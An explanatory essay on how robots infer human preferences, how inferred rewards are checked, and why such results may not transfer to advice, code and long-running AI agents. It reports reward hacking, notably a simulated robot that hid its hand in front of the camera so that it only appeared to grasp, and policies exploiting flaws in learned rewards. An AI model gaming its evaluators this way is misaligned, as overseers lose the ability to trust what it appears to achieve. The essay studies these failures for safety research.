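# Visible outcomes in robotics and hard-to-check outcomes in advice, code and long AI work

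## How robots infer what people want, and why the results may not carry over

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do, so that a machine can work towards it. Much of the research comes from robotics, where goals written by hand easily go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Somebody has to turn "a well-scrambled egg" into a formula over the robot's sensor readings. The paper argues that a simple formula which roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted.

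A reward function is a rule that gives each state or course of action a number representing how much a person wants it. An inferred reward is a reward function worked out from people's behaviour rather than written by a programmer. Roboticists usually score a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, such as every position of an arm between picking up a cup and setting it down. In the simplest and most common version, the score is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as the tilt of the cup, its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. The features are known, so only the weights have to be inferred.

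Here, the horizon of a task is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the outcome it causes in the world by which we should judge it. Roboticists often use the word for the length of a single attempt, so a robotics paper may call a three-minute job "long-horizon", although that is very short compared with the horizon of mortgage advice.

### Three kinds of evidence

In a demonstration, a person does the task, often by guiding the robot's arm through the motion by hand. In a physical correction, the person pushes the robot onto a better path while it is moving. In a comparison, the person watches two trajectories and picks one.

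A demonstration rules out a great deal, because the person could have shown any other trajectory. But people can only attend to so much at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer the mug well clear of the laptop and pay no attention to how close it passes to a bystander, so the demonstration misleads the robot about the bystander. A comparison provides less information, since one answer, taken at face value, divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. But comparisons take much less physical effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), participants rated the physical demand of answering comparisons at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while a separate group rated guiding an arm by hand at 31.7. Each group had only 12 people, and the difference in overall workload was small enough to be due to chance.

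Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all of this evidence can be treated as choices. This requires specifying the set of options the person chose from and a rule that turns each option into a robot trajectory. For a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and for a correction, all the pushes the person could have given. Hitting the off switch is also a choice. The person has chosen a trajectory in which the robot stops partway and stays still over the one it had planned, which is evidence that the plan was bad.

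### The noisily rational choice model

People do not always pick what they like best. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational choice model, in which better options are more likely but never certain. For two trajectories A and B it reads:

P(A over B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two trajectories, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that β = 0 describes someone who acts at random and an infinite β someone who acts perfectly. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so people often make mistakes when the rewards are close and make fewer as the difference grows. Adding more options only adds terms to the denominator. The model is still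 used, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

We can also use the formula in reverse, treating a person's choice as evidence about the reward. Suppose trajectory A takes a cup the long way round a laptop and trajectory B takes it straight across. We start with two equally likely hypotheses about the person. Under the first, the person cares about the laptop, and A's reward is 2 higher than B's. Under the second, the person just wants the cup quickly, and A's reward is 1 lower than B's. We set β = 1.

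- If the first hypothesis is true, the chance of choosing A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 0.88.
- If the second is true, the chance is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + 1), or about 0.27.
- The person chooses A. By Bayes' rule the probability of the first hypothesis becomes 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), which is about 77%.
- The person is asked again and chooses A again. The same step, starting from 77%, gives about 91%.

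If the third answer is B, the figure drops back to about 64%. The drop is large for one answer because someone who really cared about the laptop would choose B only 12% of the time.

The estimate depends heavily on the value of β. With β = 0.1, the first choice of A would have moved the estimate from 50% to only 54%, and with β = 5, to 99%. The click is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far the designer trusts the person who made it. The multiplication also treats each mistake as independent. If a person misjudges the distance to the laptop in the same way every time, the repeated error will be counted as several separate pieces of evidence.

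People also supply the list of hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down because cups should stay near the table, when the designer never included distance to the table among the features. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot conclude that every hypothesis on the list is wrong, so it treats the push as evidence for some other preference. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) review earlier theory on a more general problem: the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view or may not know about the motorway. Behaviour alone cannot settle which, so the researcher must either assume how people act on their goals or learn it from cases where the goals are already known. An inferred reward can therefore be wrong even when the arithmetic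 is right, so it matters whether anyone can detect the error.

### A study of physical corrections

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, reports a representative experiment from the classic period. At the time, most robots that worked near people treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, an arm gives way like a spring and returns to its original path as soon as the person lets go. If the path was wrong, the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. The researchers proposed treating the push as information about the reward instead.

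Their method has four steps, repeated while the arm is moving:

1. The person pushes, and the program spreads the push smoothly along the rest of the planned trajectory. The result is a guess at the trajectory the person had in mind.
2. The program adds up the features of the guessed trajectory and of the original plan.
3. It shifts the weights in proportion to the difference. If the guessed trajectory stays farther from the person's body, the weight on that distance goes up.
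4. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights, and the arm follows it.

The rule for the weights comes from the noisily rational model through several approximations. The main one is that the program keeps a single best estimate instead of the full probability distribution, which would be far too slow to calculate during a movement.

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tried both methods on a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each with a different built-in mistake: tilting the cup, lifting it too high above the table, or moving it over a laptop. Each person attempted each task twice with each method, for a total of 120 attempts. A full trajectory lasted 15 seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues measured how hard and how long people pushed, and how far the trajectory departed from the ideal one.

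Learning outperformed impedance control on all three measures, all with p < 0.0001. In the survey, which used seven-point scales, participants rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted the task done at 1.70 with impedance control and 5.10 with learning. Their ratings for collaboration were 1.80 and 4.80. Predictability did not improve (4.90 with impedance control, 4.70 with learning). One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

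The study had only ten volunteers, all technically minded, but the effects were large and consistent. Its design is a more important limitation. Since nobody can read a participant's private preferences, the researchers chose the "true" objective themselves and showed it to the participants beforehand. They also gave the program the two features that mattered, speed and one other for each task. The study therefore shows that people can communicate an assigned goal to a robot by pushing it when the robot's designers already know what the goal might involve, but not that a robot can discover what somebody privately wants. Assigning the goal did give the researchers a known right answer to measure against, which is rare.

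Robot reward learning had changed by 2026. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most systems learn from a signal at the end of each attempt that indicates whether the task succeeded. A growing number also use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to score progress from the video. In *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), for example, such a model checks whether the robot has completed one step before the reward for the next step switches on. The older style is still in use, as in Merker and colleagues' user study, where a robot arm again carried coffee past a laptop.

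### From robot clips to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, descends directly from this work. Christiano and colleagues kept the choice formula above but replaced the short list of hand-picked features with a neural network. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The network learned to predict their choices, and a second network learned by trial and error to behave in ways that the first one scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula. For language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions,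 collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but it is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first exposure to text. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. In the basic version of RLHF, raters compare answers without seeing what later happens to someone who acts on one.

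The robot work has also produced several general lessons for advanced AI. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, writes throughout about a human H and a robot R, but the robot stands for any autonomous system, and one of the main examples of misalignment is the recommendation software of online platforms. Hadfield-Menell also argues that a machine that is uncertain about a person's goals has a reason to seek that person's supervision.

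### The objection

The objection to applying such results elsewhere is that preferences are unusually easy to infer in robotics. The full argument has three premises about robot tasks, a contrast and a conclusion.

1. **Success is visible.** An evaluator, meaning the person or model that judges whether a result is good, can look at the cup or the shirt and tell whether the robot did what was wanted.
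2. **Horizons are short.** The outcome of a movement arrives within seconds or minutes.
3. **An inferred reward is cheap to check.** If the estimate is wrong, running the robot soon produces behaviour that is plainly wrong, at the cost of a minute and perhaps a cup.
4. Advice, code and long agentic work (jobs in which an AI system takes many steps with little supervision) often lack one or more of these properties.
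5. Therefore the success of preference inference on robots tells us little about whether it works, or whether its lessons hold, for systems that do such work.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on demonstrations, human corrections and a success-or-failure label for each attempt. The criteria for success are concrete. A T-shirt or a pair of shorts must lie folded in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. A double espresso must be ready in the same time, with no spilt coffee and no dropped portafilter. The time limit for a cardboard box is 600 seconds. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this training method for humanoid robots in shops.

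Outcomes are harder to check when a person asks an AI system whether to fix the rate on a mortgage. The answer may read very well, but the outcome takes years, and even then the person never sees what the other choice would have cost. A program can pass every test its author thought of and still fail on the next leap day. An agent that works through the night may leave a tidy summary of several thousand actions, but nobody will read the actions themselves. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which shares an author with the 2017 cup study that he or she led, lists dialogue, summarisation and open-ended writing among the "hard-to-verify tasks" for which learned rewards have been key, but adds that the quality of robot behaviour is often hard to specify too.

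The step from 4 to 5 relies on the unstated assumption that visibility, speed and easy checking helped produce the good results on robots, because researchers could see and fix their mistakes. If the inference would have been right anyway, losing these advantages matters less. The conclusion is only about how much the robot evidence is worth, so someone could accept it completely and still trust RLHF because of evidence from language models.

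The three properties often occur together, but not always. If a robot packs a vase for the post, whoever opens the parcel a week later can see at once whether the vase survived, so success is visible even though the horizon is long. The long horizon does not make the robot's reward hard to check, because someone can test the packing in an afternoon by dropping boxes of cheap crockery down the stairs.

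A robot that wipes a worktop after somebody has cut up a raw chicken is the reverse case. The horizon is very short, since the bacteria are either gone or still there by the last stroke, but the worktop looks equally clean either way.

If the robot carries a kitchen knife across a room with people in it, each trip takes seconds and anyone can see whether it ended well. The inferred reward is harder to check, because safe trips through an empty part of the room reveal very little about how it weighs a shorter path against distance from a person. Testing that trade-off requires situations in which a bad one would show, and people could get hurt in those situations. Merker and colleagues met a milder form of this problem with their coffee cup. They showed participants simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe, and a safety filter would have removed the bad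 behaviour that people needed to see to reject it.

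## How to check an inferred reward on a robot

An inferred reward function always contains some error. The usual measure of how much that error matters is regret, which is how much worse the robot does, by the person's true reward, than the best it could have done. A small error can ruin the task, while a large one causes no regret if it only concerns places where the robot never goes. Researchers can't measure regret directly for a real person, because that requires knowing the true reward, which is what they are trying to infer. They use indirect checks instead. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least effort first, since a reward function that fails one of them doesn't need further testing.

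### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest check doesn't use the robot. The researcher sets aside some of the person's choices and fits the reward function to the rest. For the choices set aside, the researcher then counts how often the function gives the higher score to the trajectory the person picked. This takes a few seconds of computing, plus the time the person spent on the extra answers. A low count is a good reason to start again, but a high count is much weaker evidence of a good reward function than one would expect.

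Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, it brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward, so the researchers could calculate preferences from it instead of asking people. They took a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already did the task well and added varying amounts of random movement to produce trajectories ranging from good to very poor. They labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories by which had the higher true reward, trained a neural network reward model to predict the labels, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward,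 and compared how often each succeeded.

| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Feeding, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network could predict most of the labels from the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. That difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, whereas the distance between them starts to rise again. A policy trained to minimize the signed difference moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In Reacher, fast joints happened to go with high reward slightly more often than not, and the policy folded the arm up and spun it. The network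 had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target, but its training data included no arm spinning that fast.

This kind of mistake is called causal confusion. The model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

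The labels in the table were perfect, unlike those real people give. When Tien and colleagues simulated people who made mistakes, two of the four kinds of mistake left test accuracy the same or higher, but the policies became far worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data that scored 98.5%. So the check does not reliably identify the better of two reward functions that both score well. The researchers chose the three tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the table does not show how common it is.

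A learned reward can have a low average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the learned reward is exactly right in 99 of every 100 recorded states but gives 1 instead of 0 in the other. The mean squared error is only 0.01. But training favors policies that score highly, so it may well produce one that takes the robot to the state with the wrong reward. If the robot stays there, the learned reward is off by 1 at every step.

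Cleverer learning from the same data does not remove the problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) contains a proof that, without further assumptions, every learning method has some true reward on which it will suffer, with a probability that stays above zero, regret of the order of

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N)

Here ε is the mean squared error that remains even for the best reward function the method can represent, and C measures how poorly the data cover the behaviour that matters. |F| is the number of candidate reward functions, N is the amount of data and R_max is the largest reward. In the example above, a term like the first one arises because the bad state takes up 100 times as large a share of the robot's time as of the recorded data, and √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Collecting more answers of the same kind shrinks the second term but not the first. This is a worst-case result, so many real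 tasks will turn out better, but nobody can tell from a good score on held-out choices whether their task is one of them.

### Comparing with a known reward in simulation

A researcher who chooses the true reward can measure errors in the inferred one directly. The researcher invents a set of weights, generates demonstrations or answers that fit them, runs the inference, and compares the inferred weights with the original ones. Once a simulator exists, this takes only computing time, and the researcher can repeat it for as many invented people as seems useful.

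Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, made two comparisons of this kind while testing a way to teach robots new features. In each task, the true reward gave a weight of 10 to a feature the robot knew about, 10 to one it did not, and 0 to keeping the cup upright, which tested whether the method could learn to ignore a feature. They first compared the learned and true rewards at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data. Then they used the learned reward to plan trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and scored those trajectories with the true reward. The second comparison is close to measuring regret, while the first can expose errors that did not affect those 100 trajectories but might affect others.

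Comparing an inferred reward with the true one can give opposite results depending on which states are used. Tien and colleagues made this comparison with EPIC, a standard measure of the distance between two reward functions. Over the states in the training data, the reward functions learned from noisy labels looked closer to the truth than those learned from perfect labels, but over the states that the policies visited later, they were further from it. Anyone who ran only the first comparison would have chosen the wrong reward function.

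The larger weakness is that this check shows the method would recover the preferences of people like the simulated ones, but not whether it has recovered a real person's. Simulated people usually make mistakes according to the noisily rational model, which the inference also assumes, so the check is easier to pass. They also never care about a feature that the programmer forgot, unless the programmer leaves one out on purpose, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues did.

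### Training a policy and watching it

The next step is to train a policy on the inferred reward and watch what it does. This takes more compute. Tien and colleagues trained each of their policies for a million steps and repeated the training three times. But it reveals the errors that the held-out choices missed, because the policy learns to do whatever the reward function scores highly. An error such as an arm spinning on the spot is visible without a statistical test.

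When a robot fails, either the reward function or the training may be at fault. Tien and colleagues separated the two causes by scoring the failed policy and a successful one with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failed policy, which spun, scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4, so the training had worked and the reward function was at fault. If the successful policy had scored higher, the training would have been the problem. Outside a simulator, a good human demonstration could replace the successful policy.

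Once somebody has seen the failure, they can use it to correct the reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a loop in which the program trains a policy on the current reward function, pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and uses feedback on the pairs to make the correction. The new data then come from where the policy went wrong. If the true reward of a trajectory is a linear function of known features, and the two policies meet certain further conditions, the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. The average per round therefore shrinks to roughly a tenth of its starting level after 100 rounds. Tien and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, a penalty for straying from the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty as well and did even worse.

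Someone watching a robot can catch only visible behavior that occurs during the runs they watch. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in 200 runs. A person who watches 20 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, and they would need to watch about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 15 seconds a run, the length of a full trajectory in the 2017 cup study, that would take only two and a half hours, not counting the time needed to put the cup back.

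### Asking the person to rate the behaviour

The person who lives with the robot should also watch some runs and rate them. An engineer can see that a spoon has gone behind somebody's head, but only the person who lives with the robot can say whether 30 centimetres is far enough from the laptop. In the cup study, ratings of how well the robot understood the task rose with its measured performance, which suggests that such ratings are informative.

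Bobu and colleagues' 2021 study, in which 12 people taught features to a simulated arm, adds a little more evidence. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain, before seeing any picture of the result, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). All 12 had a technical background, though, and the researchers warn that participants may be inclined to be positive about a study.

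Rating a robot takes a few minutes, but the rating covers only the behaviour the rater sees, and different reward functions can produce the same path across the same table. If the laptop has always stood in the same corner, a robot that avoids laptops and a robot that avoids that corner will get identical ratings.

### Putting an alignment test to the robot

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose something more like a driving test: a short list of questions, written once, that can separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. They start with a definition. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

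V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

V^π(s) is the total reward, measured by the person's own reward function, that the robot can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. Later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. V\*(s) is the same total for the best possible policy. The robot's regret is the difference between the two totals, and it must be no more than ε for every starting state, not just on average. If ε is 0, the alignment is exact.

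Testing this directly means working out each robot's whole policy and evaluating it from every state. Brown and colleagues show that checking a few inequalities can be enough if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and robot share, and if the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best by its own reward function.

The inequalities come from the person's side. Take a state s, an action a that is best by the person's reward, and an action b that is not. For each action, add up the features that the robot would collect by taking it and acting optimally for the person afterwards. Call the totals Φ(s,a) and Φ(s,b). If the robot's weights are w′, the condition is

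w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

So the robot must also score the better action above the worse one. Like the answer to a comparison, each inequality rules out one side of the space of possible weights. Brown and colleagues call the remaining side a half-space. They prove that any rational robot whose weights lie in all of these half-spaces will act optimally by the person's reward. Most of the inequalities are redundant and can be found and removed with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

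Suppose there are two features, distance from the laptop and how upright the cup is, and the person's weights are (1, 1). Removing the redundant inequalities leaves two differences. In the first, (1, −0.5), the better action gains one unit of distance and loses half a unit of uprightness. In the second, (−0.2, 1), the better action loses a fifth of a unit of distance and gains one unit of uprightness.

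| Weights | First difference (1, −0.5) | Second difference (−0.2, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (1, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | |
| Robot (2, 1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 | Pass |
| Robot (1, 3) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.2 + 3 = 2.8 | Fail |

The first robot gives the laptop twice as much weight as the cup, while the person weights them equally, but it passes because this difference never changes which action is best. Any robot with positive weights passes if its second weight is between a fifth of the first and twice the first. The other robot fails because it gives so much weight to keeping the cup upright that it would carry the cup too close to the laptop. A robot with weights (0, 0) also fails, since zero is not greater than zero. The test uses a strict inequality to exclude this robot, which is indifferent between all actions and so might do anything.

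A tester can calculate the weights without reading them from the robot's software, by asking for the robot's reward in k well-chosen states, where k is the number of features. The tester can also show the robot pairs of trajectories and ask which one it scores higher, and the number of random pairs needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. But if the tester can only put the robot in a state and see which action it takes, no finite number of these tests can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random could choose the right action every time by luck.

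Most people cannot state their weights either, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons, using a driving simulator. They asked a simulated person up to 100 questions, removed duplicates, redundant questions and those where the two options were nearly equal in value, and used the rest to test a large set of reward functions. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these tests had only six questions. In a small pilot where the researchers themselves answered the questions, accuracy fell to 72%, on a set balanced so that guessing would get about half right. To decide which reward functions were aligned, the researchers looked at a trajectory planned with each one and judged whether it seemed reasonable, so even here the test was marked against human judgment of how the car drove. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores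 states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

The tests described so far cover one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions are enough to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and state rewards. The tester has to build two artificial environments in which the robot can either stay in its current state permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

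Suppose the rewards are scaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, and the person values a particular state at 0.6. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and ε is 1, a tenth of the largest possible total. The first environment offers the gamble with a 55% chance of the best state, and an aligned robot should stay where it is. The second offers a 65% chance, and the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, it values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65, within 0.05 of the person's value. The tester sets the odds for every other state in the same way, so the same two environments cover them all. An error of at most 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.5 over all future steps, after discounting. The errors can make the best policy look up to 0.5 worse than it is and the robot's own policy up to 0.5 better, so the robot's policy can fall short of the best by at most 1,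 the ε that the tester allowed.

Calling this test "two questions" somewhat understates its size, because the answer to each is a complete policy. With 10,000 states, the robot makes nearly 20,000 choices. The tester must also know the person's reward in every state and be able to build any environment, which is why Brown and colleagues call this tester "omnipotent". This version of the test does not require a list of shared features, but it still requires a rational robot, because the tester uses the robot's choices in two strange environments to predict what it will do in a kitchen. If the robot's choices follow one reward function in the test and another at work, passing the test is no evidence of how it will behave at work.

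### When a correction fits none of the features

The half-space test cannot detect a feature that is missing from the list. If the person in the example also wants the cup kept away from bystanders, neither of the two differences includes that feature, so the robot with weights (2, 1) passes the test and then brushes past a guest. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the network that learned the reward in the Feeding task, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, but the network needed to see it to learn the right reward.

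The people who correct a robot can give the problem away. Most methods fix β, the reliability term in the noisily rational model, in advance. Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to estimate it from each push. If somebody's pushes look almost random under every hypothesis on the list, either the person is careless or the list is missing something. Their estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, k is the number of joints it can act on, and the constant λ measures how much people dislike effort. u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down. If height is one of the known features, this push is barely larger than u\*, so β is high. Someone who twists the arm to keep the cup upright also changes its height a little, but a much smaller push would have done that,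 so β is low. For example, take an arm with seven joints and set λ to 1. If ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u\*‖² is 9.5, β is 7. If ‖u\*‖² is only 3, β is 0.5. That is below a threshold of, say, 1, so the program concludes that its features cannot explain the push.

The robot can then mostly disregard the push, as it does in the 2020 paper. With β fixed, a robot that knew only about height treated attempts to keep the cup upright as evidence about height, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β instead, it barely changed the weight on height. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but the cup still tips.

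In the 2021 method from Bobu and colleagues, the robot instead asks the person for "feature traces" when β falls below the threshold. The person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as right above the laptop, to one where it is weak, about ten times from different directions. A neural network learns to compute a number that falls along each path. The program adds this number to the list as a new feature with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push, which it can now explain. The reward functions learned this way were closer to the true ones than those from a standard method that learned everything from full demonstrations, even when ordinary users had taught the features in a simulator and an expert had given the demonstrations on the real arm. However, all the users had been told which feature to teach, so it is unclear whether people can teach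 a feature they have only a vague sense of. The researchers doubt that anyone would know how to trace "comfort".

A low β can also mean that the robot has the feature it needs but has tied it to the wrong object or position. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while a vase was standing on it. Somebody then moves the laptop but leaves the vase. If the robot treats every correction it can't explain as a sign of a missing feature, its list of features will grow without limit, making it more likely to pick up accidental patterns. The paper's program uses corrections near the object to work out whether an existing feature should have moved with it. If so, the program retrains that feature on artificially varied positions. It requests new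 traces only if no feature on the list fits.

The alarm can fail to go off. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person may want something that is not on the list and still push in a way that the listed features explain fairly well. The program then treats the rest of the push as ordinary clumsiness. This problem gets worse as models improve, because a richer set of hypotheses is more likely to include one that fits by accident. Only a lot of varied input will show that no single hypothesis fits everything.

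*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, where the feature is on the list but the demonstrations give too little information about it. The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone paying attention to the laptop keeps a fairly constant distance from it, while someone concentrating on the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances. The program compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not care about the feature, and picks out the features that people seem to have neglected. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes objects that hardly anyone would care about, such as a fork. The robot then states its uncertainty in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

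Twelve people tried this on a real Franka arm carrying a mug. Each gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task using its current learned reward, and after an explanation of which feature of that reward was uncertain. On a normalised scale, the explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average. The other two conditions made it slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016, and their differences from the explanation condition were significant (p < 0.001).

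Much of the gain seems to come from knowing what the person was thinking about, and less from better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program gave the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about that feature, which was not justified in the other conditions. Without the extra weight, the demonstrations given after an explanation made the reward worse too, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations did not make the work feel measurably easier. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The researchers also arranged for the robot to always name the right feature, so the study does not test whether the program would have found that feature by itself.

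After watching the robot's attempt, participants often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though they had heard all four goals of the task beforehand and were standing next to the arm. A person can easily see that a robot is doing something wrong and still not know what is wrong with its reward function.

### What keeps the checks cheap

Almost all of these checks require repeating the task, which is easy on a robot. Someone puts the mug back, and the next attempt starts from nearly the same state. In Merker and colleagues' study, a demonstration took about 16 seconds, so if the first three are uninformative, the person can give three more.

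Simulators make repetition even easier and remove the danger. A policy can spend a million steps learning to put a spoon behind a simulated patient's head without hurting anyone. Researchers can also choose the true reward in a simulator, as they did for nearly every number in the comparisons above, and build unusual environments like the two in the alignment test.

The small number of features also matters. The worked example had two weights, and two inequalities settled it. Merker and colleagues consider every possible set of neglected features, which means 16 sets for four features and 256 for eight, but more than a million for 20. A short list of the right features also prevents errors. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs from Reacher, such as the speeds of the joints, performance improved drastically. In Itch Scratching, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant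 inputs did not help. Performance improved after someone defined what counts as a scratch and added a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

These checks depend on a person who can recognise the right result. The researchers could tell that the learned reward had failed in the Feeding task because they knew what a fed patient looks like. Without that knowledge, they could have reported only its test accuracy of 97.6%.

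## When a robot's success is hard to see

The project that developed the method used in RLHF also produced an early case of a robot whose failure looked like success. Christiano and colleagues had no true reward for new behaviours such as the backflip, so a person had to judge whether the result looked right. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

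Video from a single camera shows depth poorly, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look almost the same as a hand closed around it. Raters preferred clips that looked like grasping, the reward model gave that appearance a high score, and the policy learned an easy way to produce it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what its designers wanted. Testing the reward model on held-out choices would probably not have exposed the problem, because a model can predict raters' answers very well even when those answers are wrong.

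OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The mistake was therefore easy to correct, consistent with the objection's premise. But somebody had to notice it first, and the raters, who saw only the clips, had been rewarding it.

### Models that judge robot videos

One experiment can now produce thousands of rollouts, which are recorded runs of a trained system. Researchers increasingly use a vision-language model to label each one a success or a failure. They then use the labels to train and rank policies and to filter training data, usually treating the labels as certain. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how often such models are right.

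The study used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and kept the original researchers' labels. Three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally. Thirteen models received the instruction and recording for each attempt and classified it as a success or a failure. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

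The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Scores varied most with the kind of evidence needed to judge the outcome. The better models were close to perfect when they only had to see which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on a set of fine assembly tasks. The gap under a peg takes up a few dozen pixels in a picture that shows the whole table.

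When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success. On one set of 30 staged failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 40%, while the runner-up recognised 73%. Longer reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to involve more reasoning than right ones. A majority vote of the three best models raised the overall score by about two points but scored only 0.55 on assembly. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

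The harm these errors do depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge correctly labels 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures.

- The judge recognises 154 of the 200 real successes.
- It also passes 23% of the 800 failures, which is 184.
- It reports 338 successes, of which 154, or about 46%, are real.

The other 184 are false successes, attempts recorded as successes although the robot did not do the task. A researcher who trained a robot on the recorded successes would show it more failures than successes. The reported success rate would be 34% instead of 20%.

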